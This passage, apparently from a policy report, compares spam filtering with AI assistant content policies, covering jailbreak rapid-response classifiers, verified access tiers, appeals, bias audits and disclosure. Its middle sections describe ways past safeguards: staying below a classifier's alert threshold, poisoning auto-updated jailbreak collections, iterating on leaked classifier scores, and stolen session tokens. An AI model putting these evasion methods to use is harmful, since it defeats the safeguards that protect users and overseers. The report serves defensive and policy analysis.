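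The executive order didn't ask companies to write campaign material, and Anthropic gave a different reason for narrowing its ban, though announcing the change about three weeks after the order might suggest a connection. The change also applied to every party and to people outside politics, whereas Google created a special route for political committees.

The bias tests are a more likely response to pressure. Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's testing as part of the company's answer to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had been training for even-handedness since early 2024 and reporting bias assessments since February 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Intellectual freedom by design* that it had held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Such sessions might influence a model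 without showing up in the written rules.

Officials can also use government contracts to put pressure on assistant vendors, which they didn't do with Gmail. The Republican committees and the FTC had to allege that Google had broken a law, and the courts and the election regulator could reject the allegation. A government customer only has to decline to renew a contract. If the GSA keeps its benchmarks secret, a cautious vendor might train its model to give whatever answers it thinks the current administration wants. The public would see the same content policy as before and could detect the change only by asking the old and new models the same political questions.

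## Ways to adapt a policy and keep it open to audit

A developer can respond to strategic users by updating its enforcement faster, checking who its users are, or recording and explaining its decisions so that outsiders can examine them. Each response suits a different problem. For example, a faster update may close a new jailbreak, while a public record of changes would expose a company that quietly relaxes a rule for an important customer. Neither measure would solve the other problem.

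| Response | Main use | Status for assistants in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast updating | Evasion | In use, and tested in laboratories |
| Human checks on new training examples | Poisoning | In use in at least one commercial product |
| Verified access | Evasion through cover stories | In use for computer security and biology |
| Dated rules | Exemption | In use |
| Full log of changes to rules and enforcement | Exemption | Proposed |
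| Notices and appeals | Overrefusal | In use in a limited form |
| Audits of refusals using company records | Exemption and unequal treatment | Proposed |

### Updating from a few new attacks

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest defences against jailbreaks within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers accept some successful jailbreaks and concentrate on blocking each kind soon after it appears. They tested the idea on six known strategies. In the hardest test, they gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy that used the same trick to request other harmful things, and the researchers trained a safeguard classifier on these and on harmless requests.

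Averaged over three models, the update cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and that of variants, such as the same trick with Morse code instead of another cipher, by 93.6%. Without the imitations, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the classifier had trained on the full number of them.

Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the researchers drew their harmless test requests from the same collection as their harmless training examples, which probably made the increase smaller than it would be for other requests. They also wrote the variants in advance, so nobody in the test studied the updated classifier and looked for a way around it. Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew the method might do so, and that a quick response may come too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

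*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that does this. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a safeguard classifier to businesses that run their own assistants. When its staff confirm a new kind of attack, they supply at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training conversations, half of them acceptable, and the system retrains the classifier. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little available text, and the staff took over.

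The acceptable examples are included because the classifier can wrongly block an unfamiliar request or wrongly allow it. Before the relevant updates, it blocked 67% of acceptable role-play requests and missed 57% of harmful requests about gambling. Afterwards, it caught more than 97% of the harmful requests on each subject and blocked less than 2% of the acceptable ones.

Each update helped much less against the next threat than against the one it targeted. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of blocked requests that were harmful. On requests disguised as mathematics, the classifier scored 58 at the start and only 69 after five updates aimed at other threats. The sixth update, aimed at this disguise, raised the score to 97. Much like SpamAssassin's developers, the system was catching up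 with attackers rather than getting ahead of them. Sangfor's staff took part in the study, though the classifier also did well on attacks the researchers recreated from other people's papers.

### Time to bypass and time to respond

Spam teams judged themselves partly on how quickly they reacted. AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, the guide to a competition in attacking and defending chat models, proposes two related measures. Time-to-bypass is how long attackers should need to find a reliable way past a defence. Time-to-respond is how long the defender needs to notice the bypass and block it.

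Suppose attackers start looking for a new bypass as soon as the developer closes the old one. If finding it takes $b$ hours and closing it takes $r$ hours, the share of time in which the system is open to attack is

$$\frac{r}{b+r}$$

With $b = 100$ and $r = 20$, the system is open about 17% of the time. Halving the response time or doubling the bypass time would reduce this to 9%. But the response time includes the time before anyone notices the bypass, so if one goes unnoticed for 200 hours and then takes 20 to close, the system is open 69% of the time. Several groups of attackers working at once would raise all of these figures.

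Noticing an attack is the hard part, and AI Village reports that mature teams spend most of their time on it. Sangfor's figure of 16 to 24 hours excludes the time before anyone notices, because it starts when staff begin to confirm an attack. The tests of *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a classifier that updates itself when it detects unusual requests, also exclude this time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best performance against new jailbreaks after a median of two update steps, compared with four for LlamaGuard. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misinformation, it never began to adapt, because the requests looked ordinary.

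Sangfor's system looks for groups of conversations that differ from its training data and alerts staff once a group reaches 30 conversations. A patient attacker who sends only a few requests could stay below that number, just as small spam operations may have escaped the notice of SpamAssassin's rule writers. Developers can also pay people to report jailbreaks, as in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Such rewards work only on people who would rather take the reward than use or sell the jailbreak.

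Automatic updating also gives attackers another way to poison the system. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for new collections of jailbreaks every week or month and treats their popularity as a rough sign of quality. An attacker could publish acceptable requests labelled as jailbreaks and inflate the collection's popularity, teaching the system to block honest users. The experiments used well-established collections, so they provide little evidence of how well the system would resist this attack. Sangfor keeps a person at the start of each update to make poisoning harder. This takes only two hours per threat, although a convincing set of false examples can also fool a person.

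### Dated rules and change logs

None of this helps if the company changes the rule. OpenAI's dated versions let anyone compare the wording. A full change log would add the date each change took effect, the old and new wording, the reason for the change, and the names of any outside groups that asked for it. It would also list changes in enforcement that don't affect the wording, such as a new classifier threshold.

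The log should include test results under both the old and new rules. Suppose an assistant answers 4% of the requests forbidden by the old rule before a change, and 4% of those forbidden by the new rule afterwards. The rate looks the same even if the new version answers 12% of the requests that the old rule prohibited. With both sets of results, readers could look at the newly permitted answers and argue about whether they serve the policy's purpose.

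Existing practice falls well short of this. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page about its scheme for security workers, notes that an update on 6 October 2026 replaced a single level of access with three, but gives no reason. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* allow the company to give notice of a change by posting new terms on the same page, and the change normally takes effect at once. An outsider can then see what changed only if somebody saved the old page.

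A change log takes little work to keep, but a company can easily get around it by giving a reason so broad that it covers everything, or by training the model to apply an unchanged rule more leniently. Naming the groups that asked for a change might also discourage some that have good advice but want privacy. A log would mainly make it easier to see when a company had given way to pressure, and there is no evidence yet that it makes a company less likely to do so.

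### Access tied to verified identity

Honest and malicious requests can be identical, so a classifier that sees only the text can't always tell them apart. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" and may want either to repair them or to break in. The user's identity gives the developer evidence that the request doesn't contain.

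Suppose answering a malicious request is 50 times as bad as refusing an honest one. Fawcett's reasoning about spam then implies that the assistant should refuse a request if the probability of malice is above 1/51, or about 2%. If 5% of the ordinary users who send a certain request are malicious, but only 0.1% of the verified users who send it are, the assistant should refuse the ordinary users and answer the verified ones. The 5% and 0.1% are invented, and a developer would have trouble measuring the real rates.

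OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* shows how the levels differ. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused to write code demonstrating a published software flaw, but the version for verified defenders wrote it. The version for verified defenders refused to run the attack on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a small group of defenders, complied with that request. OpenAI still blocks verified defenders from activities such as stealing passwords.

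Anthropic divides its own programme into three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking for flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, with delays |
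| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and several other activities. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for the top tier. Anthropic says even approved users may run into mistaken refusals.

OpenAI runs a similar programme for biology. It accepts organisations whose research fits their institutional mission and requires them to report any misuse within 24 hours. In a separate launch in April 2026, OpenAI gave selected business customers access to specialised models (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). OpenAI admitted in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards could cause "high friction" for some researchers with good purposes.

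All this shows that verified users get different answers, but not that they misuse those answers less. To show less misuse, the companies would have to publish how often they found misuse at each level and how many applicants they accepted and rejected.

The requirements burden some applicants more than others, as in the model of Milli and colleagues. A large security firm can easily produce its certificates. To reach Anthropic's middle tier, a smaller firm without the usual accreditations must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent client reference or similar document. An independent researcher can't apply for that tier, and users of the free plan can't join the programme. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data, which may be difficult for a firm that has promised its clients confidentiality.

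Requiring a company to have been registered for a year works rather like sender reputation, because a criminal can't create a year-old company overnight. But a criminal could steal an account from someone who has already passed the checks. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members of OpenAI's security programme must show government identification and, since September 2026, log in with a physical device. Members who don't comply return to ordinary access.

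A thief can sometimes get into an account without logging in. After a user signs in, the service stores a session token on the computer so that the user doesn't have to sign in again, and malicious software can copy that token. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* found tokens for various services, including AI services, in data from 5,871 infected computers. Another Okta report, *Inside the underground market for AI access*, says misuse of stolen AI accounts is harder for investigators to trace. Okta sells protection against such theft, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the weakness is real. Restricting a model to chosen customers isn't enough either. *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, April 2026) discusses how members of an online chat group got into an Anthropic model that was not open to the public.

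Verified access is also an exemption, like Google's programme for political senders, but here the operator can defend it by pointing to work that its ordinary rules obstruct. It may still erode the policy, depending on who gets access and what they do with it. If a company admits its largest customers on weaker evidence than it requires from small ones, it undermines the policy without changing the public rule. Checking a random sample of approved applications could detect this.

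### Notices of reasons and appeals

An honest user whose request is refused may not know whether it broke a rule or the classifier made a mistake. When OpenAI's system blocks a security request, it shows a notice that the chat was flagged for a possible cybersecurity risk, with a suggestion to rephrase the request and a link to the verification programme. Honest users with badly worded questions should rephrase them, but people also find jailbreaks by rephrasing.

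The notice probably gives little help to an attacker, who already knows from the refusal that this wording failed. A notice that identified the offending phrase or gave the classifier's score would help much more. The attacker could change one phrase at a time and watch the score fall, instead of learning only whether each attempt succeeded.

Appeals are limited, and in the cases below the company that made the decision also judges whether it was right. Anthropic (2026) told a customer in its security programme by email that approved users could report a suspected false positive on a form and that staff would review the block. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI's biology terms give it similar freedom.

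The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must generally tell the user which rule or law it relied on, which facts it considered, whether it used automation and how to challenge the decision. The user can complain to the platform for free, and qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. The user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. The act was written with posts and accounts in mind, so closing an assistant user's account is much closer to the decisions it covers than refusing to write a paragraph is.

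The act makes an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which in practice covers much of what people call spam. A platform doesn't have to give reasons to someone who sends a million fraudulent advertisements. The exception is sensible, but it also lets a platform avoid giving reasons by putting a sender in that category, even though an honest sender would want to dispute that decision.

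Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million entries that eight large social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that the platforms had only partly followed its design and that many entries were inconsistent. A similar database for assistants would need fixed categories and regular checks against the original decisions, so that people could tell whether the explanations were true.

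Appeals are also a poor way to measure errors. Suppose an assistant refuses 1,000 requests, 20 users appeal and 15 win. Reviewers can't apply that 75% success rate to the other 980 refusals, since the people with the best cases may be the most likely to appeal. If reviewers took a random sample of 200 refusals and found 30 mistakes, they could estimate an error rate of 15%, give or take about 5 percentage points. The developer should be careful about training on successful appeals, because a group of attackers could submit many plausible but made-up stories.

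### An audit of unequal treatment

Random samples of refusals can show how often an assistant makes mistakes, but testing for political favouritism takes a different design. Suppose an auditor sends pairs of requests that differ only in the party's name, and the assistant really refuses 5% for one party and 8% for the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

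$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05\times0.95+0.08\times0.92)}{(0.08-0.05)^2} \approx 1{,}055$$

requests for each party. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, which means that an assistant with no gap would fail the test about one time in twenty. The 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The other term in the numerator measures how much the refusals vary by luck. Smaller gaps need far larger tests, and telling 5% from 6.5% would take about 3,770 requests per party.

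This formula treats the two sets of requests as unrelated, although in a true pair they share a topic, a tone and a task. An assistant that refuses one version because it asks for a threatening message will probably refuse the other as well. Such pairs reveal no difference between the parties, so only the pairs with one refusal count. If $d$ is the share of pairs with exactly one refusal, the auditor needs about

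$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-0.03^2)}{0.03^2}$$

pairs. Suppose the assistant refuses both versions in 4% of pairs, only the first party's in 1% and only the second party's in 4%. The refusal rates are still 5% and 8%, but $d$ is 5%, and 428 pairs are enough. If the two refusals in a pair had nothing to do with each other, $d$ would be 12.2% and the auditor would again need 1,055.

The requests must also be varied. Sending 100 pairs ten times each produces 1,000 results but tests only 100 topics and wordings, and one odd pair could account for much of the gap. The 1,350 pairs in Anthropic's test of even-handedness would be enough to detect a gap of this size overall. But those pairs covered nine kinds of task, with only about 150 for each on average, so the test could easily miss a gap confined to fundraising emails.

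If the auditor finds a gap, either the party's name or chance caused it, because nothing else changed. But the gap isn't unequal treatment if changing the name also changed something relevant, such as whether a claim is true. A request to attack a party for how it voted may rest on a true claim about one party and a false one about the other, and the assistant could refuse the false one under a rule against misinformation. The auditor could check for this by having people from both parties verify the facts in every pair, or by using invented candidates with identical records.

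If the gap remains, it might come from the classifier or from the model itself. The developer, or an auditor with the developer's cooperation, could find out which by repeating the test with the classifier turned off.

### Outside auditors

On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. By the same date, they will aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

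The agreement describes controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a subject that most of a content policy doesn't cover. An auditor could check all of these controls without looking at any refused campaign messages or asking which customers had won exemptions. The companies could widen the auditors' task, but the published commitments don't require it.

The European act is stricter. It requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report. A company still has some influence over the audit because it pays the auditor and can choose a firm that asks easy questions. A regulator could reduce that influence by choosing the auditor, but this would be risky where officials have a direct interest in the assistant's political answers.

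To examine a content policy properly, auditors would need samples of refusals and answers, old versions of the model, the list of exempt customers and the records behind rule changes. Some of this material would be private conversations, so the company would have to remove names or let auditors read them on its premises. Auditors should also run some tests from ordinary accounts without warning, because a company that recognises its auditor's account could give it a better-behaved version of the model.

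### What to publish and what to hold back

Auditors can read secret material under a promise of confidentiality, but anything a developer publishes for honest users will also reach attackers. One proposal is to publish the rules, the error rates and every change, while withholding the details of how the detectors work.

| Published item | Value to honest users | Value to attackers |
|---|---|---|
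| Written rules and examples | Shows what they may ask for and when to appeal | Shows which cover stories the rules accept |
| Acceptable requests refused, by subject | Reveals overrefusal | Little |
| Forbidden requests answered, by subject | Shows whether the safeguards work | Points to the weakest subject |
| Dates and details of changes | Reveals loosened rules | Shows when to try again |
| Thresholds, training examples and scores | Helps experts find faults | Reduces the number of attempts needed |

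Gmail has used a version of this compromise for years. Google publishes its rules, and its dashboards show senders their compliance, complaint rate and reputation, but not which words or signals sent a message to spam. Most of the data takes up to a day to arrive, the compliance ratings can take a week, and Google may leave out days when a sender sent little mail. Google says the omissions protect privacy, but together these limits also make the dashboards nearly useless for testing one message at a time.

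A spammer can still test Gmail's filter with a test account, so Gmail's secrecy can only slow evasion. Testing an assistant is even easier. Attackers can discover much of its rules by asking, which weakens the case for keeping them secret. The case for withholding scores and thresholds is stronger, because they would help attackers succeed in fewer attempts.

Partial disclosure can leave out the number people most need. None of the eight dashboards Google describes shows the share of a sender's mail that went to the spam folder, which was the main issue in the dispute over political email.

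An assistant's developer could publish the share of acceptable requests that the assistant refuses for each subject, using a random sample that outsiders have checked. A single average could hide frequent refusals of biologists' requests. Publishing the share of forbidden requests that the assistant answers is riskier. If the public learned that it answers 30% of forbidden requests about one kind of fraud, fraudsters would know which requests to try. The developer could therefore give auditors this figure immediately and publish it after fixing the problem.

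Even secret detectors tend to lose their value once attackers adapt, as in the simulation by Dritsoula and colleagues. A developer could therefore publish old thresholds and training examples some time after replacing them, which would let outsiders check its past decisions. Before publishing, it would have to make sure the new detector still caught the old attacks, since some spammers seem to have gone back to tricks that SpamAssassin had stopped looking for.
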